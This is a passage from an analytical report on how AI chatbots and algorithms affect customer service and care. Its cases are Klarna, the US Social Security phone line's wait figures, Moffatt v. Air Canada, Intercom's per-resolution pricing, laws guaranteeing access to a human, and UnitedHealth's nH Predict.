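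Siemiatkowski came close to describing an objective failure himself, because he blamed the measure Klarna had used and didn't say that the chatbot had given wrong answers. He called investing in the quality of human support "the way of the future for us", which makes sense if Orosz was right about the filter. A chatbot that takes the easy questions leaves human agents with the hard ones, so a company that also economises on those agents lets down the customers who need them most. Klarna hasn't confirmed that this is what went wrong.

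Ivanova reports that Klarna had only two freelance agents in May 2025, in a pilot that Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". They could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. A Klarna spokesperson said the company still wasn't replacing other people who left and was "very much still AI-first".

In September, the day before Klarna's shares began trading in New York, Siemiatkowski repeated the point, saying that Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting course, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). Klarna's website then listed just over two dozen open jobs. Siemiatkowski also had a reason to talk about growth that week. He said investors wouldn't cheer a $2 million saving on software and would look at growth and at what Klarna offered its customers.

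Klarna ended 2025 with 2,795 employees, 18% fewer than a year earlier. Since 740 had left, it must have hired between 110 and 170 people, depending on which of the report's two starting headcounts is right. Meanwhile, the chatbot's share of the work grew. By November 2025, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, as CXM (2025) reported from the company's earnings call.

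By early 2026 Klarna was presenting its smaller workforce as a success again. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna (2026) told investors that headcount had fallen by 49% since 2022 while revenue had grown by 104%. It reported revenue of $1.24 million per employee. Outsourcing inflates this figure, because agents at other firms help serve Klarna's customers but don't count as its employees.

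### What Klarna has published about quality

Klarna has disclosed much more about costs than about quality. In May 2025, the month of the Bloomberg interview, it reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction, down 40% from $0.32 two years earlier. That drop is measured from early 2023, so it includes about a year of savings from before the chatbot launched. Klarna also said customer satisfaction had held steady since the launch (Customer Experience Dive, 2025).

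Within one month, the company said satisfaction was steady and its chief executive said quality had dropped. Both could be true, because average satisfaction can hold up while a minority of customers get much worse service, as happened at Alibaba. Siemiatkowski may also have relied on complaints or his own impression, or exaggerated the problem to draw attention to the new human service.

Customer survey scores could help settle this. Klarna asks customers who have contacted its first-line support whether their problem was solved and how satisfied they were. The customer chapter of its 2025 annual report describes both measures but gives no results for either. The employee chapter does report the overall satisfaction score from the staff survey, which was 78%, up from 77% a year earlier.

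Klarna's public claims about the chatbot have included resolution times, a relative drop in repeat inquiries, and comparisons of satisfaction without the underlying scores. They have not included the figures that would show whether the AI solved problems or only ended chats: the share of chats it passed to a person, the share of customers who gave up, and satisfaction for different kinds of problems.

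According to the annual report, customers can ask for a human agent or a callback if the chatbot can't resolve their issue. This is a real safeguard, but the report gives no maximum wait, so a customer could wait an hour for a person and the policy would still be met.

### Commonwealth Bank and Ford

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted that its assessment had been wrong and reversed all 45 job cuts.

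The two accounts of the calls don't necessarily conflict. The bot could have handled 2,000 calls a week while the total rose for other reasons, in which case the bank still needed its staff.

But even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week looks too small to justify the cut. It works out to about 44 calls for each of the 45 workers. If a call takes ten minutes, that is roughly seven hours' work, or one day of a five-day week. Unless the calls were unusually long, the bank would have been cutting about five times as many jobs as the bot had replaced.

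So the bot may have worked well, and managers drew the wrong conclusion from it. The workers could see the queues and had a union to dispute the figures. Customers who waited longer could not see the queues and had no union, and without the workers' union the bank might have taken much longer to notice the mistake.

Ford's problem was a lack of expertise. In 2026 it put 350 experienced engineers on quality work after its automated checks fell short, though it kept using AI. An automated check can look for a known fault in thousands of designs, but somebody first has to describe the fault. Engineers who have watched parts fail for decades know about many faults that nobody wrote down. When they leave, the company loses that knowledge, and even a better AI model can't learn it because there are no records of it.

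This matters for any company that shrinks by attrition, because the company doesn't choose who leaves. It saves on salaries at once, but may not notice the loss of an engineer's knowledge until a part fails years later.

### How common reversals are

Nobody seems to have a good count of the companies that cut staff for AI and then rehired. The most quoted numbers are forecasts from firms that sell advice on the subject. Gartner, a research company whose clients include customer service executives, predicted in early 2026 that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles.

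In Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced their number of agents because of AI. If half of that group rehired, as Gartner forecast, about 10% of all the organisations surveyed would cut staff and then rehire. The forecast also doesn't specify how many people would be rehired, so a company that cut 500 jobs and rehired 20 people could count.

Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, predicted that in 2026 employers would quietly refill half of the jobs they had cut because of AI, but offshore or at much lower pay. It also reported that 55% of employers regretted such layoffs. That figure doesn't measure rehiring, since a manager can regret a layoff because it was badly handled or because the savings were disappointing.

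Ivanova cites a survey of 2,000 chief executives by IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting. The executives said that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the promised return, and nearly two-thirds said that fear of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. These answers make premature job cuts plausible, but an AI project can disappoint without any job cuts. McDonald's, for example, spent three years on AI ordering at its drive-throughs. The system made mistakes, including an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets, and the company dropped it rather than rehiring staff.

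Klarna shows why it would be difficult to count the companies that cut staff for AI and then rehired. Its chief executive's statements suggest that it reversed course, but its headcount does not.

### Other explanations for cutting and rehiring

Some cuts that companies attribute to AI would probably have happened anyway. Klarna had already laid off a tenth of its staff in 2022 and shrunk by another fifth in 2023, which looks more like a correction for overhiring than the result of replacing workers with AI. In its prospectus, Klarna credited AI and a sharper focus for the reductions, and AI is a more attractive explanation to give investors than overhiring.

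Companies can also cut staff and rehire because of the economy. If a company cuts staff in a weak year, introduces a chatbot, and then hires in a strong year, it will seem to have reversed its decision about AI. Telling the two causes apart would require comparing it with similar companies that had no chatbot, and none of the surveys does that.

A company can rehire without regretting the cut. If Forrester is right about offshore and lower-paid replacements, many employers will have people doing the work again and still keep much of the saving. Freelance contracts like those in Klarna's pilot can also save money, because the company pays agents only when it needs them. The agents then bear the risk of a slow week. Customers may still be better off, because they can talk to a person.

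Finally, some companies cut staff and do well. Klarna (2026) reported 27% revenue growth for the second quarter of 2026, and Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports 12% for the third, along with a smaller net loss. These figures would be hard to explain if poor service had been driving away large numbers of customers.

They are weaker evidence about the quality of service, though, because merchant fees made up about 57% of Klarna's revenue in 2024, according to Fintech Takes' breakdown of the prospectus. Merchants pay Klarna because it helps them sell more, and most shoppers never contact support. A shopper with an unresolved refund can stop using Klarna, but a merchant would have reason to leave only if a great many shoppers did.

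## The US Social Security phone line: shorter reported waits and what they leave out

Unlike Klarna's shoppers, Americans who depend on Social Security can't switch to another provider. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement, survivors' and disability benefits to about 75 million people, and its national 800 number receives tens of millions of calls a year.

In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), the Social Security Administration lost thousands of staff, expanded its automated phone service and reported much shorter waits. Phone service did improve, but callers waited far longer than the reported figure suggested. Much of the later improvement seems to have come from moving employees from other work to the phones, rather than from AI.

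### The changes of fiscal year 2025

The most detailed account is *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested. The line moved to a new cloud-based phone platform in August 2024. The old platform could take about 12,000 calls before callers started getting busy messages, while some single queues on the new one could take 40,000. The new platform also included a chatbot that answered 74 common questions.

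The phone staff shrank from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June 2025, as the agency encouraged employees to leave or retire early. In July it began taking about 1,000 field office employees off all their usual work each day to answer phones. Field offices are the local branches where people apply for benefits and sort out problems in person.

The line reportedly served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before, including those who got only automation and never reached an employee. Calls handled by automation rose from about 300,000 a month to almost 2.9 million. The reported wait peaked at 30 minutes in January 2025, during a surge of calls about a new law that affected 3.2 million people's benefits, and fell to 7 minutes by September.

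The automation figures are unreliable, though. Until April 2025 the agency counted automated answers instead of calls, so a caller who asked two questions could count twice. With the corrected method, automation handled about 2 million calls a month from May to September. Fewer people were calling by then, so the miscount explains only part of the difference. The starting point is also uncertain. A table the Social Security Administration compiled in 2026 lists nearly a million automated calls a month in early fiscal 2024, about three times the audit's figure. By that table, automated calls roughly doubled in two years instead of growing almost tenfold. The 65% rise in callers served includes the miscounted months, so it is probably also too high.

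### How the agency calculates the wait

The agency's main measure is the *average speed of answer*, the average time callers spend on hold before an employee picks up. If the expected wait is more than five minutes, the system offers a callback. A caller who accepts the first offer counts as having waited zero minutes, however long the callback takes.

Most callers who reached an employee did so through a callback. In fiscal 2025, employees answered 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold and called back 23.8 million others. The callers on hold waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Counting every callback as zero gives

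(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / (9.3 + 23.8) ≈ 16.6 minutes

This is close to the 15.9 minutes that Nextgov gives as the reported figure for the year. (The audit and the Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* both give 15.) But the callbacks took 108.6 minutes on average, and putting that in place of the zero gives

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) / (9.3 + 23.8) ≈ 95 minutes

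So the average caller who reached an employee had waited about an hour and a half, roughly six times the reported figure.

The same calculation works for single months. The audit's text doesn't give monthly totals for the two groups, but dividing the speed of answer by the hold time gives the approximate share of callers who held. The last column of the table uses that share.

| Month | Average speed of answer (minutes) | Wait on hold | Wait for a callback | Estimated average wait for an employee |
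|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 12.7 | 51 | 109 | 95 |
| January 2025 | 29.7 | 100 | 152 | 137 |
| September 2025 | 7.0 | 19 | 62 | 46 |

Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than holding, so the last column overstates the burden. People can cook dinner while they wait, but they need to keep the phone within reach because the system stops calling after three unanswered attempts.

Counting callbacks as zero-minute waits also means that the average wait falls when more callers accept callbacks, even if nobody gets help sooner. This happened to some extent in 2025. About 30% of callers who reached an employee in January had waited on hold, compared with about 21% in June. Had the share stayed at 30%, June's reported wait would have been about 19 minutes instead of 13. A better chatbot wouldn't fix this, because the problem comes from the agency's choice to count callbacks as zero.

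### Calls that ended without help

None of these averages includes people who never got through. About 25 million calls ended that way in fiscal 2025, compared with 33 million that employees answered. Some callers hung up on hold, after an average of 22 to 38 minutes depending on the month. Others missed their callbacks or got a message to try later because the queues were full. The agency also cancelled any callbacks it hadn't made by the end of each day, so those callers had to call again.

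The number of people who never got help is probably much smaller than the number of failed calls, because somebody who gets three busy messages and then gets through accounts for three of them. Critics sometimes treat these calls as people. Warren, for example, told Nextgov that tens of millions of callers couldn't get help by phone at all. The problem also shrank during the year, with calls abandoned in the queue falling from 3.4 million in January to 911,000 in September.

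Much less is known about the callers who got only automation. The agency's survey was open only to people who had spoken to an employee, and 87% of respondents said their issue was resolved on the first contact. There is no comparable measure for the 35 million automated calls, which were just over half of those the agency counted as served. The agency reviews transcripts and collects comments through its website, but neither shows how many callers got what they needed.

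A call counted as handled by automation if the system served the caller without passing them to an employee, a measure close to the containment rate. Someone who got a useless answer and hung up would apparently count as served, and might count again after calling back. *I Don't Think We Can Trust This Report* (2025), a post on a blog about Social Security, asked how much of the year's jump in calls came from failures like this. The agency has published nothing that would answer this. Another 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system without responding or completing a task from May to September, when it handled about 10 million calls.

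### An accurate number with a misleading name

The SSA Office of the Inspector General correctly concluded that the published phone figures were accurate and that service had improved, but critics are also right that the main figure misled the public. The auditors reproduced the figures from the agency's phone data, which confirms the arithmetic but not that "speed of answer" measures what most people would call a wait. Even with callbacks counted in full, though, the estimated wait fell by about two-thirds between January and September.

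The Social Security Administration (2025) described the number misleadingly when it announced that the audit had found a drop in the "average wait time" from 30 minutes to 7. In September, callers who held waited 19 minutes, and those who took a callback waited about an hour.

In July 2025 the agency also removed hold and callback waits from its performance website. Nextgov reported that its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers the agency changed the measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. A live display of long waits might discourage callers, but that doesn't justify leaving the figures out of monthly or yearly results.

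In March 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that a draft of the audit included a "total wait time" averaging 46 minutes to over two hours. The figure disappeared after the agency reviewed the draft, according to the passages Common Dreams quotes. The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things* adds that the *Post* had seen the file's version history. In *Trump is Illegally Undermining Oversight of His Social Security Sabotage*, Altman (2026), who runs the advocacy group Social Security Works, called the change a clear violation of the inspector general's independence.

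Agencies commonly comment on draft audits, so the review alone isn't suspicious, and neither account gives the auditors' reason for the deletion. The published audit still contains the figures needed to estimate the deleted range, and the estimates in the table above, from 46 minutes in September to 137 in January, match it. But the deletion removed the only figure readers could have compared directly with the agency's 7 minutes.

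### AI, borrowed staff or the new platform

The auditors credited the new platform and the staff moves. Without a comparison group, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, but the monthly figures give some idea.

From January to June 2025, the speed of answer fell from 29.7 minutes to 13.3 while the phone staff shrank by a tenth, so extra staff didn't cause the drop. The surge of calls was ending, which probably explains much of it, and more callers were taking callbacks. In July the field-office employees arrived, and the speed of answer fell to 7.5 minutes, although the line served more callers than in June. This second drop is the best evidence that the borrowed staff mattered, and it wasn't only an effect of the counting rule, since hold and callback waits fell too.

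Automation probably also helped. From May to September, it handled about 2 million calls a month and employees handled 3.1 million. If half of the automated calls had gone to employees instead, employees would have had about a third more calls to answer. The real share is unknown, and some of these callers would have used the older automated menus anyway.

The next year's figures point more strongly to people. This comparison, from the Social Security Administration's table, covers October to April of each fiscal year.

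| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 20.3 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| Calls to the 800 number | 58.8 million | 48.3 million |
| 800-number callers served by employees | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |
| 800-number callers served by automation | 24.7 million | 13.2 million |
| Field-office callers served by employees | 15.3 million | 11.8 million |

The reported wait fell by more than half while employees answered 31% more calls and automation handled far fewer. The corrected counting method explains part of the drop in automated calls but doesn't affect the employee figures. There were also fewer callers, which would have shortened the queues anyway.

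The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* cites reports that the agency reassigned another 500 field-office employees in December 2025, 800 people who processed claims and other requests in January 2026, and more in February. The Center, a left-leaning research group, says many of them had never served the public directly and got only a few hours of training.

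Bisignano has given technology more of the credit. "You can't just throw people at problems in this day and age," he told a House hearing in June 2026, according to *Social Security chief touts customer service metrics* (2026), an article on Rep. Larson's website. But the agency relied largely on adding staff to the phones, and it took them from other jobs.

### What happened in the field offices

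The auditors didn't examine the field offices, though managers reported seeing no major problems there. Workers gave a different account in NPR's *Efforts to shrink Social Security's phone wait times are putting a strain*. One in Monroe, Michigan, said that after the employee who answered their office's phones moved to the 800 number, everyone else had to answer them on top of their own work. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official now at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, said many callers can't finish their business by phone, so a field-office employee eventually has to handle it. Answering those callers faster may only shift their wait to the field office.

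The call figures partly support the workers. Between the two periods in the table, employees served 5.4 million more callers on the national line and 3.6 million fewer at field offices, a net gain of 1.8 million, or about 6%. The drop at field offices may not mean lost service, because those offices received fewer calls and automation took over some of the rest.

Wait times for field-office visits have a measurement problem similar to the one with callbacks, because they leave out the wait for an appointment. The average wait inside an office fell from 29.7 minutes in early fiscal 2024 to 20.8 minutes two years later, and people with appointments waited only about 6 minutes. But in August 2025, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, most people who wanted to claim retirement or survivors' benefits had to wait more than a month for an appointment.

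While phone service improved, some of the agency's backlogs shrank and at least one grew. The Center cites reporting from December 2025 that local offices had over 12 million unprocessed transactions and the agency's processing centres another 6 million. By April 2026 the processing centres' backlog was down to 4.9 million, lower than two years before, and the number of initial disability claims awaiting a decision had fallen by nearly a third. But the number of disability appeals awaiting a hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026.

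Employees' views were more negative than most of these figures. *The Social Security Administration Is Bleeding Staff*, from the Center for American Progress, cites a survey in which 65% of employees said service quality had declined over the past year and 70% said speed had. Overworked staff may exaggerate, but they also see problems that the agency doesn't count.

### The figures through late 2026

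For all of fiscal 2026, the agency reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes, down from 28 in fiscal 2024, and no busy signals in the last six months. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) also includes the agency's claim that automation handled 40% of calls. From October to April, automation handled 27% of calls received, or 37% of those served. Unless automation's share grew a lot over the summer, the 40% figure probably leaves out callers who never got help.

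The agency's monthly figure for July 2026 was lower still, with an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes (Social Security Administration, 2026). The answer rate, or the share of callers who got through, was 75% from October to April, up from 48% a year earlier.

An average of 0.6 minutes could mean that almost everyone reaches an employee at once, or that nine in ten callers take a callback and the rest hold for six minutes. The second is plausible, since the agency said in January 2026 that self-service or callbacks resolved 90% of calls (Social Security Administration, *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements*, 2026). The average wait for a callback would settle the question. The agency was tracking it at the time of the audit, but had stopped publishing it by March 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

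## Air Canada's chatbot and who pays for a wrong answer

The Social Security Administration has published nothing on how many callers got a wrong answer from its automated system, or what those answers cost them. In a Canadian case, somebody did work out the cost of one wrong answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay $812.02 to Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. (All sums in the case are in Canadian dollars.)

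### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could get the lower fare if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer included a link to the bereavement travel page, where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip.

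Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee said whether passengers could claim the reduced fare afterwards. Moffatt then bought two one-way tickets at full price, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the discount on November 17, the day before the flight home.

In February 2023 Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could fix it. Instead of paying, the airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

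Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The chat took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may well have been fixed text that somebody forgot to update. A more accurate chatbot would have prevented the first mistake, but not changed the airline's decision to keep the money after it knew the chatbot had misled a customer. That decision looks more like a failure of objectives.

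### What the tribunal decided

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

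Rivers treated the claim as *negligent misrepresentation*. To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and was made carelessly, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. The airline's best argument was that the reliance wasn't reasonable, since the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust one page of its site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other.

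The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Its own figures add up to damages of $670.88, but the decision contains two $10 addition errors, both of which reduced the award.

The airline also cited its tariff, which contains the contract terms for its flights, but didn't submit the relevant part. Rivers found that it hadn't proven this defence, so he didn't have to decide whether well-drafted terms could have protected the airline.

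As Business Law Today notes, this was not a court decision, so its authority is limited. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) called it an incremental step in the law, which had previously dealt with people's liability for automated tools they had programmed in advance. That seems right, because Rivers applied the same rule he would have applied to an ordinary web page, and the rule doesn't depend on how advanced the software is.

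### Why a small award changes little

A company that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes should want to prevent them, but how strongly depends on how many customers file claims. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers a year, and each loses $650. Only 2% of them bring a claim, and all of those win. Each claim costs the company $650 in damages, $125 in fees and $500 in staff time, or $1,275 in total. The expected cost of a wrong answer to the company is then

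0.02 × $1,275 = $25.50

which comes to $25,500 a year. If it would cost $100,000 a year to have somebody check the chatbot's answers against company policy, the company saves $74,500 by not checking. The 980 customers who never claim lose $637,000 between them. Checking pays for itself only if about 8% of misled customers claim.

The company can do even better by settling. If it refunds the 20 customers as soon as they threaten to sue, it pays $13,000, and no tribunal rules on its chatbot. By this logic, Air Canada should have paid Moffatt in February 2023.

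Few people will spend over a year pursuing $650, and many won't know they have a claim. Someone who reads the correct policy afterwards may assume they misunderstood the chatbot. Moffatt had a screenshot, which most people wouldn't have.

The calculation leaves out the revenue that wrong answers can bring in and the cost of bad publicity. Moffatt told the tribunal that they would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would have to pay full fare, so Air Canada sold two tickets because of the chatbot's mistake. Bad publicity can easily cost an airline more than $812, but newspapers covered this case partly because it was new, and the tenth airline to lose such a case will probably get much less attention.

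### From the vendor to the customer

Many companies rent their chatbot from a software vendor, but the vendor usually bears little of the loss from a wrong answer. In contracts for business software, vendors commonly refuse to guarantee that the output is accurate and limit what they owe to roughly a year's fees. Large buyers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a smaller company that has to compensate a customer often can't recover the money from the vendor.

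The company can in turn try to pass the loss to its customers, who have nobody to pass it to. Its terms of use can warn that the chatbot makes mistakes and that customers should check anything important. Rivers's reasoning suggests that a warning buried elsewhere on the site wouldn't help the company much, since he didn't expect customers to double-check one page against another. A clear warning next to the answer might, because relying on the answer would then be less reasonable. That warning costs the company nothing, but every customer who takes it seriously has to look up the answer again, which defeats the purpose of having a chatbot.

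Intercom sells a customer service agent called Fin and charges companies $0.99 for each conversation it resolves. Intercom currently counts a conversation as resolved when, after Fin's last answer, the customer either "confirms the answer was satisfactory" or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". It calls the second kind an assumed resolution. Intercom confirms on its help page that a customer who is frustrated with an answer and simply leaves counts as an assumed resolution, and that the company using Fin pays for it.

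| What the customer does | Counted as resolved? | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | Yes | $0.99 |
| Leaves after an answer, satisfied or not | Yes | $0.99 |
| Leaves, then returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom reverses it | None |
| Doesn't reply to a clarifying question from Fin | No | None |
| Asks for a person and gets a handover | No | None |
| Asks for a person, then goes quiet when asked for more information first | Yes | $0.99 |

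The last row applies only if the company has turned on a setting for collecting that information. It seems to conflict with Intercom's statement elsewhere on the page that it never charges when a customer asks for a human.

Moffatt got a clear answer, believed it and left, so the chat would have counted as resolved under this definition. Nothing suggests that Air Canada used Intercom. Moffatt came back by email, but that would not have changed the count, because Intercom reverses a resolution only when the customer returns to the same conversation. A user raised this gap on Intercom's forum in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026).

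An assumed resolution is close to containment, except that the vendor charges for it. At the invented firm from the beginning, the AI solved 50 problems, 30 customers reached a human and 20 gave up. If those 20 left after an answer, the vendor would bill for 70 resolutions, or $69.30, including $19.80 for customers it hadn't helped. With an easy handover, those 20 customers would reach a human, which would cost the firm money and lose the vendor the $19.80.

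Charging per resolution is probably better for customers than charging per message or per user, because a vendor that earns nothing from a failed conversation has a reason to improve its product. By default, Fin hands over customers when it detects frustration, and Intercom doesn't charge for that. But it does charge for some handovers that the client company has planned in advance, which weakens the incentive to avoid them. *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, Fin's own guide for buyers, warns that a conversation can count as resolved "while still delivering a poor experience".

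It is unclear how many assumed resolutions are really failures. One business complained in a forum post, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, that Fin hadn't solved 9 of the 16 tickets it had marked as resolved. The business put Fin's true success rate at 12.5% of its 40 tickets, although 7 out of 40 is 17.5%. One unhappy client's 16 tickets are weak evidence of the average failure rate, but a buyer could run the same check on its own conversations in an afternoon.

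### Laws on reaching a person

A right to speak to a human wouldn't have helped Moffatt, who spoke to one on the day of the chat. People ask for a human when they know something is wrong, and a confident wrong answer gives them no reason to. Such a right would help the customers who give up, and several governments are working on one.

Spain already has such a law. *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2025) covers utilities, passenger transport (including airlines), post, telecoms and finance, as well as other consumer businesses that have at least 250 employees or exceed certain financial thresholds. Telecoms and finance mainly follow their own rules. Companies covered by the law may not offer only automated service. A customer dealing with a chatbot or phone menu must be able to ask for a person at any moment, and companies must answer 95% of these requests "on average" within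 three minutes. They may not hang up on callers because the wait is long.

The law entered into force on December 28, 2025, and companies have until December 28, 2026 to adapt (KPMG, 2026). The deadline still stood in October, according to *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026).

The Social Security figures show a weakness in the three-minute rule. If "on average" means that the fastest 95% of requests must have an average wait of under three minutes, a company could answer 75% of requests at once, leave another 20% waiting 14 minutes, and leave the last 5% waiting for any length of time. A stricter reading would require the company to answer each of the 95% within three minutes, and regulators or courts may have to settle which reading is right.

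Spain's law is stronger on enforcement. Companies have to prove that they comply, and accredited auditors must check their quality measurements every year. Authorities can also penalise breaches under general consumer law. This helps with the problem in the invented calculation, because a regulator can act even if only 2% of customers complain. PR Noticias' *La Ley SAC abre una nueva batalla regulatoria para las grandes empresas* (2026) presents the law as a new regulatory battle for large companies, but their detailed objections are less clear. Cost is an obvious concern, since meeting a three-minute target at the busiest hour requires staff who have less to do at other times.

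The European Union has no general right of this kind yet. The law firm Freshfields lists narrower ones, such as a right to human intervention when buying financial services at a distance. On November 11, 2026 the European Commission proposed a broad consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It includes a right to a human contact person, which the Austrian party SPÖ (2026) welcomed as tangible progress. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases it pursues itself, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposal, so the details may change.

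Industry groups had asked the Commission to pause the plan and enforce existing rules instead, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *New EU consumer law's scope and ambition splits industry and advocacy groups*. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, argued that EU law already guaranteed transparency and human oversight where companies use automation. This is only partly true of access to a person. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, pointed out before the proposal that consumers talking to a chatbot had no cross-sector right to human contact. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2026) raised what seems a more serious concern in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, urging the Commission not to burden start-ups and small businesses too heavily with any such right.

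That concern applies even more to the American proposal. The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would make businesses disclose that they are using AI at the start of a customer service contact, and transfer customers "immediately" on request to a human in the United States. Each business would have to certify every year to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, whether it had complied. Unlike Spain's law, this part of the bill has no minimum company size. The commission could exempt some businesses from a related duty to disclose where their staff are, but not from the AI rules. As written, the bill would require a two-person online shop with a chatbot to have someone in the country ready to take over at any hour the chatbot is running.

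The bill's second aim is to keep call-centre jobs in the United States. Employers that move call-centre work abroad would go on a public list and generally lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans for five years. The Communications Workers of America, a union, strongly supports the bill, according to Senator Gallego's office. Industry analysts have warned that it could create more problems than it solves (Mitchell, 2025, *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*). The two aims can conflict, because a customer with a billing problem might rather speak to an agent in Manila now than wait an hour for one in Ohio. Senators introduced the bill in July 2025, and PolicySoup's *S. 2495 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee. If it passes, the AI rules would take effect a year later.

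## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the length of nursing-home stays

Laws like Spain's assume that customers are better off when a person takes over from a machine. American health insurers say a physician already makes every final decision to refuse care on medical grounds. The dispute over UnitedHealth, the largest of them, is about whether that physician really decides. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home stays for older patients and uses an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long each stay will last. Patients' families say UnitedHealth treated the estimate as a limit. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps with planning.

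### Why shorter stays pay

Medicare is the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and nursing homes directly. More than half of members have instead chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer pays for their care. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, however much care the member uses (Medicare Rights Center, *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*). Within limits set by regulators, the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend.

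Medicare Advantage insurers must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers. That includes a stay in a *skilled nursing facility*, a nursing home that offers rehabilitation after a hospital stay, if the patient needs daily skilled care that only such a place can practically provide. Honest reviewers can disagree about whether a patient meets this test, and a lot of money depends on the decision. The average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), while 30 days of care at home cost about $1,900 in 2022. The insurer is in a similar position to Hart and colleagues' contractor, who keeps the savings and has promised a quality that no contract can fully describe.

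Nursing homes have the opposite incentive. In a March 2023 story that appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described how nursing homes made large profits for decades by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. So a shorter stay can be better for the patient as well as cheaper. Tom Scully, a former head of the Medicare agency, founded naviHealth on that idea. He offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left the hospital, in return for a share of the savings. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion.

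### What the algorithm does and who decides

STAT's story and a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), largely agree on the steps:

1. nH Predict takes in details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function.
2. It finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and uses their records to estimate the length of the stay, the discharge date, the progress the patient will make and the help they will need afterwards.
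3. A care coordinator at naviHealth, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs to be there.
4. At each review, the coordinator collects records from the nursing home and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators can't refuse care themselves.
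5. The medical director decides whether coverage continues.

About 1,500 coordinators handle ongoing stays, and naviHealth has roughly 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023.

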